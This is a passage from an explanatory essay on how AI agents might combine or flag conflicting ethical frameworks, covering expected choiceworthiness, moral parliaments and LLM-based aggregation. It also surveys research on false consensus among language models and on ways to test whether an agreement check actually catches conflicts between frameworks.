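Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, connect such problems to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow showed that a deterministic voting rule can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter's preferences always decide the outcome. FROBO's adjusted credences violated the first of these requirements. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this result only by assuming that the theories' scores share a scale.

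### Fanaticism

Even on a shared scale, a theory that hardly anyone believes can decide the outcome if its scores are large enough. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an earlier scenario involving FROBO, in which the robot can hold back a fire in only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains a collapsed person. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is only a 50 percent chance that they are at home.

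The left room scores −1 and the right room −2 under a utilitarian theory. Under a deontological theory with a strict duty to save the person in view, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. FROBO has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the deontological one.

- Left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- Right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

FROBO goes right, although it has 99 percent credence in a theory that favors going left. Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness always allows this kind of result. For any set of options and existing theories, someone can add a theory with as little credence as they like and give it scores extreme enough to determine the ranking of the options.

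It is less clear that the robot has made a mistake. If the −10,000 only reflects a choice of units, FROBO should rescale it. But Szabo and colleagues assume the scores already share a scale, so the number means leaving the collapsed person would be thousands of times worse than anything at stake for the utilitarian. People insure their houses against fires that are less than 1 percent likely, and a small chance of a terrible wrong might deserve similar caution.

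Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. One is a trimmed average, which drops the most extreme scores for each option, up to a chosen amount of credence at each end. Trimming 10 percent removes the deontological theory from FROBO's calculation, and the robot goes left. The other is to choose the option with the highest median score, weighted by credence. In the hospital case, the medians are 0 for A, 10 for B, 2 for C and 6 for D, and multiplying the consequentialist scores by 100 doesn't change them. A serious drawback of the median is that any theory with more than half the credence decides every case, however much is at stake according to the others.

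### A version built from language models

Takeshita and colleagues describe their system as the first implementation of expected choiceworthiness, although Ecoffet and Lehman had trained agents with closely related methods three years earlier. They fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-v3 separately on the utilitarian, deontological and virtue parts of ETHICS. The virtue model selects which of 695 character traits best fits an action, and the action's score is how positive the word for that trait is. Takeshita and colleagues gave all three theories equal credence because philosophers support them in roughly equal numbers.

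On short descriptions of everyday actions, the combined system matched 82.3 percent of commonsense labels. Individually, the virtue model matched 77.1 percent, the utilitarian model 76.5 percent and the deontological model 71.5 percent. A simple majority vote among three predictors with those accuracies would be right 84.5 percent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, so moral theory isn't needed to explain the improvement.

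Three doctoral students in philosophy also judged the system's rankings of paired actions. They agreed with the system on 14 of 16 usable pairs and with Delphi, the model trained on popular opinion, on 13. All three thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gives reasons. The tests included no moral dilemmas, so they show little about how the method performs when theories seriously conflict.

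Takeshita and colleagues divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation across the options under consideration, since it is hard to choose a representative set of all possible actions. When there are only two options, this makes the gap between their scores the same size for every theory. With equal credences, the calculation is then just a majority vote, which ignores how strongly each theory prefers its choice. The final ranking also doesn't show any disagreement, although a designer could display the three models' separate outputs beside it.

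### Agents that learn under several theories

Ecoffet and Lehman use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their agents move around small grid worlds based on trolley problems. Each ethical theory has its own reward, and the designer sets the credence in each one in advance.

Ecoffet and Lehman's first method, Nash voting, gives every theory an equal budget of votes to spend over a whole episode. At each step, a theory can vote for or against any action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting by credence. Through training, each theory learns to spend its budget to its own advantage. This makes differences in the theories' units of value irrelevant, but it also rewards tactical voting. A theory that only slightly prefers one action may spend everything on it, so an acceptable compromise that isn't any theory's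 favorite can't win. A theory also has no reason to spend less in an episode where it has little at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman often had trouble getting the votes to stabilize.

Their alternative, variance voting, doesn't let theories vote tactically. It estimates the total choiceworthiness expected from each action under each theory and divides by a standard deviation, as in the hospital calculation, but it takes the variance across all the situations the agent encounters. Suppose an agent faces ten equally common decisions with two options each. The consequentialist gap between the options is always 2. The deontological gap is 2 in nine of the decisions and 20 in the tenth, which involves a lie. The standard deviations are then 1 and 3.3. In the tenth decision, the deontological gap becomes 20 / 3.3 = 6.1, which is larger than the consequentialist gap of 2. In the other nine, it is only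 0.6, so the consequentialist gap is larger. If the agent rescaled every decision separately, the two theories would always tie.

Variance voting seems the most sensible way to rescale scores, but it requires a good sample of the decisions the agent will face. Irrelevant options also affected it more than Nash voting in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments. The agent outputs a single action, which doesn't show whether the theories disagreed. However, the agent still keeps separate estimates for each theory, so a program could compare them and flag any disagreement.

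### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates for each theory negotiate as in a parliament. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner and divides her credence among four theories. Three require her to maximize the welfare of different groups: only humans (40 percent), vertebrates (30 percent) or all animals (10 percent). The fourth only forbids pork (20 percent).

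| Dinner | Theories that permit it | Total credence |
|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Human welfare | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Vertebrate welfare, no pork | 50% |
| Lentil curry | All-animal welfare, no pork | 30% |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most probable, she eats the pie. If she picks the dinner most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine. Newberry and Ord think a parliament would probably choose the curry because no theory strongly objects to it. It would work like this:

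1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes and propose new options.
3. They vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance equals its share of the vote.
4. The option with the most votes actually wins.

The imaginary lottery gives the majority a reason to bargain. In the hospital case, suppose each theory has ten delegates. Without negotiation, B gets 20 votes and C, the lie, gets 10, so the delegates expect a one-in-three chance of the lie. For the deontologists, that lottery is worth (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × (−20) = 0, compared with 10 for a guaranteed B, so they would give up a lot to win over the consequentialists. The consequentialists expect 8.67 from the lottery and 8 from B, so they need only a small concession. A delegate might instead propose an option that nobody had listed, which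 the other methods don't allow. One such option is E, reassigning the slot honestly and reporting the error. In the earlier calculation, E was better than the lie even for a consequentialist, so everyone could vote for it.

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises, but this can depend on the delegates being averse to risk. Suppose two theories have equal credence. One option scores 10 under the first theory and 0 under the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 under both. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rules out the compromise, because it averages 4 and each extreme averages 5. Delegates who care only about their average result would also reject it, since an even lottery between the extremes is worth 5 to both sides. They would accept it only if avoiding a 0 mattered more to them than getting a 10. The parliament's clearer advantage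 is that multiplying a theory's scores by 100 doesn't give that theory more delegates.

The main theoretical objection is that a parliament's preferences can be circular. If three equally credible theories rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, a two-thirds majority ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and another ranks C above A. If the parliament votes on one choice at a time, the agent could therefore make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series. Voting on all future decisions at once would prevent this, but is impossible in practice.

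In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a parliament with language models as the delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer, and the other two edit it in turn. All three then score the finished answers from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest weighted total is chosen.

In one example about sharing food on a desert island, the deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares based on calorie needs, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The final answer drops the deontologist's equal shares, even though it reads like a consensus. Agents that debate or edit one another's answers may also converge for reasons unrelated to their theories.

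Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring step. They gave the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples with human scores under each theory, then asked them to score 20 new answers. Compared with a baseline that gave one score for all three theories, the total squared error fell by 35, 72 and 64 percent, an average of 57 percent. The baseline was weak because it received no examples and no single number can match human scores like 0.1, 1 and 0.8. The remaining errors were typically between 0.22 and 0.25 points per score. The human scores were also somewhat inconsistent. A question about breaking a promise when something more important comes up appears twice among the examples with the same answer, but with virtue scores of 0.8 and 0.6.

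### Treating theories like sensors

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, borrow a method engineers use to combine readings from several sensors. Their system, AMULED, first trains an agent to do a task and then adjusts its behavior with moral feedback from a language model. The model evaluates each situation from five ethical perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. For each perspective, it assigns the available actions degrees of belief that add up to 1, with higher values for actions that seem better.

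AMULED then gives each perspective a weight, which is lower the more its beliefs differ from the others' and also depends on how evenly it spreads its belief. It takes the weighted average of the beliefs and combines it with itself four times using Dempster's rule, as if five sources had all reported it. Dempster's rule is a formula from Dempster–Shafer theory for combining separate pieces of evidence. When all belief is in single actions, the rule multiplies the beliefs for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1.

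Suppose four perspectives give B a belief of 0.7 and C a belief of 0.3, and the fifth gives the reverse. The four that agree each get a weight of 4/17, and the fifth gets 1/17, or about 6 percent rather than an equal 20 percent. The weighted average for B is 0.68, which Dempster's rule raises to 0.68⁵ / (0.68⁵ + 0.32⁵), or about 0.98. The combined belief in B is close to certainty, even though no perspective gave B more than 0.7 and one gave it only 0.3.

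Discounting the outlier makes more sense for thermometers than for ethical frameworks. If four thermometers read 20 degrees and a fifth reads 35, the fifth is probably broken, but a deontologist who alone objects to a lie may be applying deontology perfectly. The final multiplication also treats the same average as five independent pieces of evidence, although a single language model produced all the beliefs.

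The researchers tested AMULED in two simple simulations. In the first, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to find milk and should comfort five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. AMULED learned to do this well, though a handwritten reward worked better. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes recommended going right even when its own output mentioned a sleeping baby there.

In the second, a car on a five-lane road has to avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. An agent trained on simulated human feedback made about ten rescues with about four collisions. Dubey and colleagues report that AMULED rescued more grandmothers than that agent but fewer than an agent with a handwritten reward, which changed lanes and crashed excessively. Oddly, an agent using only the consequentialist perspective favored staying in lane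 and rescued fewer people than agents using the other perspectives. This raises doubts about how faithfully that perspective represented consequentialism. Nobody with ethical training assessed any of the decisions.

This method hides disagreement between the frameworks more completely than the others do, because the language model gives its feedback only during training and the finished agent has no separate scores to inspect. Dubey and colleagues recommend the system for routine, low-stakes tasks and as a supplement to human oversight.

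### Combining models within each theory

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan and colleagues had several language models score 42,501 everyday disputes from Reddit. Each model rated how acceptable the behavior was, from 0 to 1, under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

The method starts with a rough guess about how each model scores acceptable and unacceptable behavior, and uses it to estimate the probability that each case is acceptable under each theory. It then uses those probabilities to refine the guess about how the models score, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Models that separate the two kinds of case clearly and consistently get more influence. In a test of this weighting, a fake model that gave random scores of 0 or 1 badly distorted a simple average but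 had little effect on the weighted consensus.

The researchers then retrained the models that differed most from the consensus, changing little more than the internal representations of words such as "deontology". The table shows how well each retrained model agreed with the consensus, measured by F1 score.

| Group and retrained model | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Four models from different families, Llama2-13B | 37.7 to 59.0 | 41.6 to 49.8 |
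| The same four plus Moonshot, Llama2-13B | 38.8 to 44.9 | 40.8 to 46.7 |
| Four Llama models, Llama2-7B | 39.8 to 37.9 | 43.1 to 39.1 |

Retraining failed in the all-Llama group, probably because those models had hardly any consensus to learn from.

The method keeps five separate scores for every case, so the output still shows conflicts between theories. The deontological and utilitarian scores had the lowest correlation of any pair, at 0.55, and the justice and virtue scores had the highest, at 0.83. A designer could therefore use the method within an agreement check to merge several models' analyses under each framework before comparing the frameworks.

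The method removes disagreement among the models about what a theory implies. The researchers acknowledge that they aim for coherence rather than correctness, and no philosopher checked the consensus. If most of the models misread deontology in the same way, retraining will teach that mistake to a model that had it right. The method also estimates a single reliability for each model across all five theories, so a model that understands deontology unusually well gets no extra weight on deontological questions.

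### Combining theories or combining people

The same formulas can weight theories by how many people support them instead of by how likely they are to be true, and some authors switch between the two without much comment. Szabo and colleagues, for example, define a theory's credence as the degree to which a society supports it. The choice of definition affects how bad fanaticism looks. When a robot follows deontology at a credence of 0.01, it has ignored almost everyone if that number means 99 percent of the public are utilitarians, but it is being cautious about a small risk of doing something terrible if the number is the probability that deontology is true.

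Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate three tasks. Moral aggregation weighs the relevant features of an option, such as honesty and pain. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible facts and possible moral theories, as expected choiceworthiness does. Social aggregation combines the judgments or preferences of different people. They argue that designers can't avoid difficult moral questions by asking the public, because deciding whose views count, how to measure them and which voting rule to use also requires moral judgment.

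People who accept the same evaluation of the options can still reach different decisions if they apply different rules to it. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. One consideration favors removing it (protecting children) and one counts against removal (suppressing a historical document). Two considerations favor keeping it (its historical importance and its place in the public domain) and one counts against keeping it. If an option needs two favorable considerations to be permissible, the system must keep the photograph. If a single unfavorable consideration rules an option out, neither choice is permissible.

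If a poll found that most patients prefer a comforting story to an upsetting truth, the hospital would have a good reason to reconsider its policy. But the result wouldn't show that deontology permits the lie, and a designer shouldn't enter it as a credence in consequentialism.

### Combining or flagging

Combining frameworks is the better choice when a decision can't wait for a person's judgment. A driving system has no time to ask a manager which lane to take, and reinforcement learning needs far more moral judgments than any group of people could provide. The appointment desk can wait for an answer, since a short delay usually does little harm.

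Combining scores into an average can hide how much the frameworks disagree. Suppose C in the original hospital example had scored −2 under consequentialism, −4 under deontology and −2 under contractualism, instead of 10, −20 and 2. All three frameworks would then have ranked the options B, D, A, C. But all four averages would have stayed the same, including C's −2.7, so someone who saw only the averages couldn't tell whether the frameworks agreed about the lie or sharply disagreed.

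A large winning margin can't replace a flag, because it measures only the distance to the runner-up. B beats D by 4.7 points in both versions, but the disagreement is about C. A more informative figure is how far the credences would have to change before another option won. If deontology and contractualism share the remaining credence equally, B wins on the original scores until the credence in consequentialism exceeds 90 percent. Dividing the scores by their standard deviations lowers this threshold to 83 percent. A manager who puts little credence in consequentialism could deal with such a flag quickly, whereas a case where the winner changed at 40 percent would deserve more thought.

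A hospital could also use both methods. The program would flag the case as before and attach the combined ranking as a fallback. If nobody responded before the holiday, the agent could carry out B instead of leaving the slot with the wrong patient. The hospital would have to approve this arrangement beforehand and exclude any option that a framework forbids. The record should still show that the frameworks disagreed, so a manager can review the decision.

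## How false consensus arises and how to detect it

A fallback ranking attached to a flag is useful only if the check raises the flag. When the three rankings match for reasons other than the frameworks, the agent goes ahead and no manager sees the case. This false consensus is hard to notice because it leaves the same record as an easy decision. It has at least five causes: one model may write every analysis, different models may share the same mistakes, the analyses may influence one another, the procedure may push them towards agreement, or they may all start from the same faulty description.

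### One model in every role

Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, measured the first cause with a simulated policy debate called the AI Council. Three language models each argue for one of three policies, criticize the other two and respond to criticism of their own. Seven evaluators, each instructed to judge from one value perspective such as security, performance or simplicity, then read the whole debate and rank the policies without seeing one another's rankings.

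Sela ran 120 of these deliberations, half about child welfare and half about affordable housing. In 50, one small model, Mistral-7B, filled every role. In the other 70, each evaluator was a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. First-choice concentration measures how far the evaluators agree on the best policy. It would be zero if the votes were spread evenly, and 100 percent if all seven evaluators chose the same policy.

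| | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare: concentration | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Child welfare: average votes for the top policy | 5.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Housing: concentration | 46.0% | 22.9% |
| Housing: average votes for the top policy | 4.5 of 7 | 3.4 of 7 |

The value perspectives were the same in both conditions, so much of the original agreement must have come from Mistral-7B. With Mistral-7B alone, public housing won 23 of the 25 housing debates. With seven models, public housing won 12 of 35 and rent control won 15. But Mistral-7B was the only model Sela tested alone, and it is far weaker than current models. A stronger model might keep the perspectives much more distinct.

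Some of the extra disagreement wasn't genuine either. Three of the seven evaluators had the same security perspective but still behaved differently. Gemma2-9B consistently supported established methods, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguments about performance. In an agreement check, differences like these would produce false alarms.

Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score, from 0 to 1, how well each evaluator reasoned from its assigned values. Sela gave Claude the definition of the perspective and the reasoning, but not the vote. In the child welfare debates, pairs of perspectives that ought to conflict, such as security and risk tolerance, agreed 42 percent of the time. In half of those agreements, at least one side had reasoned poorly from its values.

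Sela then gave more weight to evaluators with higher fidelity scores. Concentration on child welfare fell further, to 40.8 percent, because the least faithful evaluators had mostly sided with the majority. On housing, concentration rose to 26.6 percent, though not significantly, because the two most faithful perspectives tended to favor deregulation. Sela calls this a tradeoff between fidelity and diversity.

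An agreement check should put fidelity to each framework ahead of variety among the models. If faithful analyses agree, the agreement is real, and choosing models for their variety would produce flags that had little to do with ethics. Giving an unfaithful analysis less weight is still the wrong remedy. A supposedly deontological analysis that doesn't follow deontology needs to be redone, because counting it at 60 percent only makes the mistake harder to see.

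### Different models, same mistakes

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

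Models also tend to make the same errors in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

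High confidence doesn't rule out a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, both usually gave it with high confidence, though the sample had only 46 questions.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time,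 whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The earlier calculation for correlated judges illustrated this problem with invented numbers, and Kohli's results show it in real models.

Choosing models from different companies is the obvious response, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their individual error rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the rate is

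*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim in 9.8 percent of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving both error rates reduces it to 4.2 percent.

Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activations. With that method, the measured rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 percent for same-family pairs to 8.9 percent for different-family pairs. With a second method, it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A designer may therefore gain more from a more accurate model than from one made by another company, even though accurate models share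 a larger proportion of their mistakes.

None of these experiments involved applying an ethical theory, but models that learned Scanlon's contractualism from the same articles could easily misread it in the same way. Models do make similar moral judgments. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the leading models' labels for moral cases matched one another more closely than the human annotators' labels did.

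### Analyses that influence one another

Designers sometimes let analyses respond to each other, hoping that criticism will improve them. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, measured how such conversations affect moral judgments. Six models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the benefit of many people. Each model first answered alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed the same dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment.

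When the dilemma involved direct, personal harm, as in the footbridge case, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale rose by about 80 percent. All six models shifted this way, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

Why the models shifted is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that the groups became more impartial overall, but in their results for individual models, none became significantly more impartial and three became significantly less so. Five of the six became more willing to harm one person for the sake of others.

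Deontologists and utilitarians disagree most about direct harm, so a drift towards utilitarian answers there would remove the conflicts that a check is supposed to flag. However, the models in this experiment had no assigned framework, and a detailed definition of deontology might keep a deontological analysis from drifting. Sela's results with small models aren't encouraging. In an earlier version of the AI Council, evaluators could reconsider after reading one another's criticisms, and they tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticized.

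Discussion can also remove facts from agents' answers. For *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background of 710 ethical disputes from Reddit into short facts. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position, and let the agents talk for three rounds. Before the discussion, every fact that mattered to the dispute appeared in at least one agent's answer. After a discussion in which all the agents could read each other's messages, 47 percent of those facts still appeared with GPT-4.1, 77 percent with Gemini 3 and 78 percent with Qwen 3.5. Meanwhile, the agents' positions moved closer together.

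These figures probably overstate the loss, because an agent may still be using a fact that it no longer mentions. But discussion clearly increases the loss. On a separate set of news issues, GPT-4.1 lost 68 percent of the important facts over three rounds with discussion and only 19 percent over three rounds without it.

The groups also tended to settle on the answer the model gave when asked directly. Their majority position matched that answer in 66 to 76 percent of the ethical disputes, which is moderate evidence because two unrelated yes-or-no answers can easily match half the time. In a further test, Wan and colleagues used clear cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. Groups got 19 percent of these cases wrong, although the starting positions the researchers assigned may account for some of the errors.

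Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but did little to preserve the facts. Mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen models slowed the loss but did not stop it. These results are another reason to write each framework's analysis in a separate conversation.

### Procedures that produce agreement

The rules of a discussion can affect whether models agree as much as its content does. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) found that groups of six small models usually converged on one answer to a moral question within four rounds, and they identified peer pressure as a common reason. But they had chosen a prompt that would lead to a single answer on most questions.

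In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) show how much a debate's format can change its result. Three agents debate a dilemma as the person who must decide, the person most affected and a third party. The researchers tried four formats on the same five dilemmas.

| Format | Debates ending in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Agents choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents may propose new actions, and a moderator looks for a synthesis | 9% |
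| Agents accept the synthesis, accept it with changes, or reject it | 0% |
| The moderator adds the requested changes, and agents accept or reject the result | 95% |

The last figure covers only the debates that reached the final vote. Of 100 debates, 18 produced no synthesis to vote on, and 78 of the other 82 ended in full agreement.

Cooper and Velásquez interpret the jump as evidence that agents revise their positions when somebody deals with their objections. Considerable evidence supports this. The final proposal addressed an average of 2.98 of the three agents' requests, and a compromise that gives people what they asked for deserves more support. Agents rejected it in only 4 of 246 votes, always in roles whose interests it seriously damaged. Replacing the moderator with a model from another company made little difference.

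But the last format also removed the option to "accept with changes", so agents with minor reservations had to choose between yes and no. In the third format, nobody rejected the synthesis, and full agreement was zero because every agent wanted a different change. A yes-or-no vote on the original synthesis would help separate the two explanations. If most agents also accepted the original, the change in voting options would explain much of the result.

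The 6 and 95 percent figures also measure agreement about different things. In the hospital case, a moderator might propose E, the honest reassignment plus a report to staff. All three frameworks could genuinely rank E first and still disagree about whether C, the lie, is better than B.

Stakeholders can also make concessions that ethical theories can't. A patient may accept a lie in return for an earlier appointment next time. If deontology forbids the lie, adding an apology doesn't make it permissible, and an analysis that approves the lie with an apology is no longer deontological. A designer who likes a moderator's proposal should add it to the list of options and get new, separate rankings.

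### One faulty description

Three faithful analyses can all be wrong if they share a faulty description, as in the example of the agent's booking authority. An agent that writes its own description may also miss something important, such as a note in the sicker patient's file that they are abroad until after the holiday.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice what is morally relevant. In the first experiment, six models and a group of laypeople answered questions about 12 short moral cases from earlier research. Nearly 600 assessors without specialist training in ethics compared pairs of answers and rated every model at least as highly as the laypeople.

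Published cases of this kind make the morally important features easier to identify, because they include the relevant facts, leave out most distractions and use loaded words such as "steal". For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided loaded words. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than laypeople at identifying the morally important features. The gap was modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score implies that an assessor would prefer its answer to a layperson's about 41 percent of the time.

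These models are old, and the humans had an advantage because Kilov and colleagues selected the best of several human answers for each case. Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople, which could mean the skill is widespread or the assessors couldn't recognize expert work. Still, the reversal between the two experiments is a good reason to distrust scores from tidy test cases.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a plan by Haas and colleagues for evaluating moral competence that lists morally irrelevant considerations among the main difficulties. The greater danger may be that irrelevant details hide important facts. Trivial additions made little difference in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit disputes, but the important facts there were already easy to see. In an appointment desk's records, an important fact might be hidden among dozens of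 routine entries.

Models also overlook people affected by a decision. When Cooper and Velásquez asked four models to think through everyday dilemmas step by step, 15 to 31 percent of the answers named at most one person with something at stake. A prompt that required the model to list everyone affected, follow the consequences for each and state what was uncertain reduced this to about 1 percent or less. The same instructions would be useful when the agent writes the case description. A second model could also write a description from the original records, and a program or person could compare the two before any framework analysis begins.

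### Testing with known-conflict cases

The most direct way to test a check is to give it cases on which the frameworks are known to disagree. If the test set has 40 such cases and the check flags 22, the detection rate is 22/40, or 55 percent.

With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method gives a 95 percent interval from the observed rate *p* and the number of cases *n*:

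- The center is (*p* + 1.96²/2*n*) / (1 + 1.96²/*n*) = 0.598 / 1.096 = 0.546.
- The distance to either end is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 1.96²/4*n*²) / (1 + 1.96²/*n*) = 0.147.

The interval therefore runs from about 40 to 69 percent. Even at 69 percent, the check would miss nearly a third of conflicts like these. With 160 cases and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 47 to 63 percent.

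A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a check that flagged cases by coin toss would detect about half of the conflicts. The designer should also run the check on cases where the frameworks share a first choice. If it flags 2 of 40 such cases, or 5 percent, it can distinguish the two groups but reports agreement much too often.

The 18 missed conflicts deserve the most attention. Comparing each analysis with the experts' ranking shows which framework the model got wrong. For example, if most of the missed conflicts depend on whether small losses add up, the problem is probably in the contractualist instructions.

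### Changing a fact that matters to one framework

The earlier fidelity tests changed one fact at a time. Testing every combination of two facts can show whether a model has blended the frameworks. Keshmirian and colleagues used a psychological questionnaire built on this principle. It varies whether an action has good consequences separately from whether it breaks a moral rule.

In the hospital case, the first fact could be whether the less sick patient finds the system-fault story easier to hear than the plain explanation. The second could be whether a system fault caused the error. If it did, C is no longer a lie.

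| | The fault story is false | The fault story is true |
|---|---|---|
| The story is easier to hear | Consequentialism prefers C to B; deontology forbids C | Consequentialism prefers C to B; deontology permits C |
| The story is harder to hear | Consequentialism prefers B to C; deontology forbids C | Consequentialism prefers B to C; deontology permits C |

A hedonistic consequentialist's preference should depend only on the row, and the deontologist's ban should depend only on the column. If the consequentialist analysis rejects C whenever the story is false, it includes the deontological objection to lying.

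### Comparing with the model's own ranking

A model's habits are easiest to see when the prompt names no framework. The designer gives the model the same facts and options, asks for a ranking, and compares it with the three framework rankings.

A model's deontological analysis may match its usual answer simply because deontology implies that answer. The informative cases are those where experts say deontology's first choice differs from the model's usual answer. Suppose the analysis names the wrong first choice in 12 such cases, each with four options. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the model's usual answer about 4 times. If it does so 10 times, the model's own preference is probably influencing the analysis.

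Ding and colleagues tested ten prompts on trolley problems, including one with no ethical framing. In a dilemma about self-sacrifice, the models chose to sacrifice themselves every time under both this neutral prompt and the utilitarian one, but 69 percent of the time under the deontological one. The utilitarian instruction therefore made no visible difference in that dilemma, and only the deontological one showed that the models could answer otherwise.

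The ranking without a framework isn't neutral, either. When Madur let five models name the framework behind their verdicts, utilitarianism and deontology accounted for at least 75 percent of the answers. A model that departs from contractualism during a contractualist analysis is therefore likely to move towards one of the other two frameworks in the check, which makes agreement more likely.

### Swapping labels and definitions

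Models may attach a framework's name to a verdict they have already reached. To test for this, the designer can put the definition of consequentialism under the heading "deontology", and vice versa. In the hospital case, a model given the consequentialist definition should still rank C first. If it ranks B first, it is responding to the word "deontology", not the definition.

A contradictory heading might confuse the model, so a fairer version calls the definitions "Theory 1" and "Theory 2". *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a related design with three kinds of instruction: one that mentions no framework, one that names a framework, and one that names it and adds its definition from *MoReBench*. An evaluating model then gives each answer up to two points each for using the framework's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting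 the conclusion with it, but none for mentioning the framework's name.

Adding a theory's usual name to its definition is harmless if the rankings stay the same. If they change, the designer should leave the name out. If removing the definition and leaving only the name doesn't change the rankings, the model is relying on whatever version of the theory it learned in training, which may not be the one in the specification.

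### Using different models

Sela's design gave each perspective its own model, so a difference between two evaluators could come from their values or from their models. A better test has every model write every analysis. With three models and three frameworks there are nine rankings of each case, and the designer can compare two kinds of pair:

- Nine pairs have the same framework but different models.
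- Nine pairs have the same model but different frameworks.

On known-conflict cases, rankings by different models under the same framework should match much more often than rankings by the same model under different frameworks. If the same-framework rankings share a first choice 80 percent of the time and the same-model rankings do so 30 percent of the time, the frameworks are determining the results. If the figures are reversed, each model is mostly giving the same answer whatever the framework. The experts' rankings are still necessary because this test can't reveal a misreading that all three models share.

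Some shared errors can be detected without experts. Gorbett and colleagues ask models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Two models that accept both claims must share a mistake, whichever claim is true. In an agreement check, one could ask separately whether B ranks strictly above C under contractualism and whether C ranks strictly above B.

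This gives only a minimum. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models accepted in their experiments. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as correct agreement.

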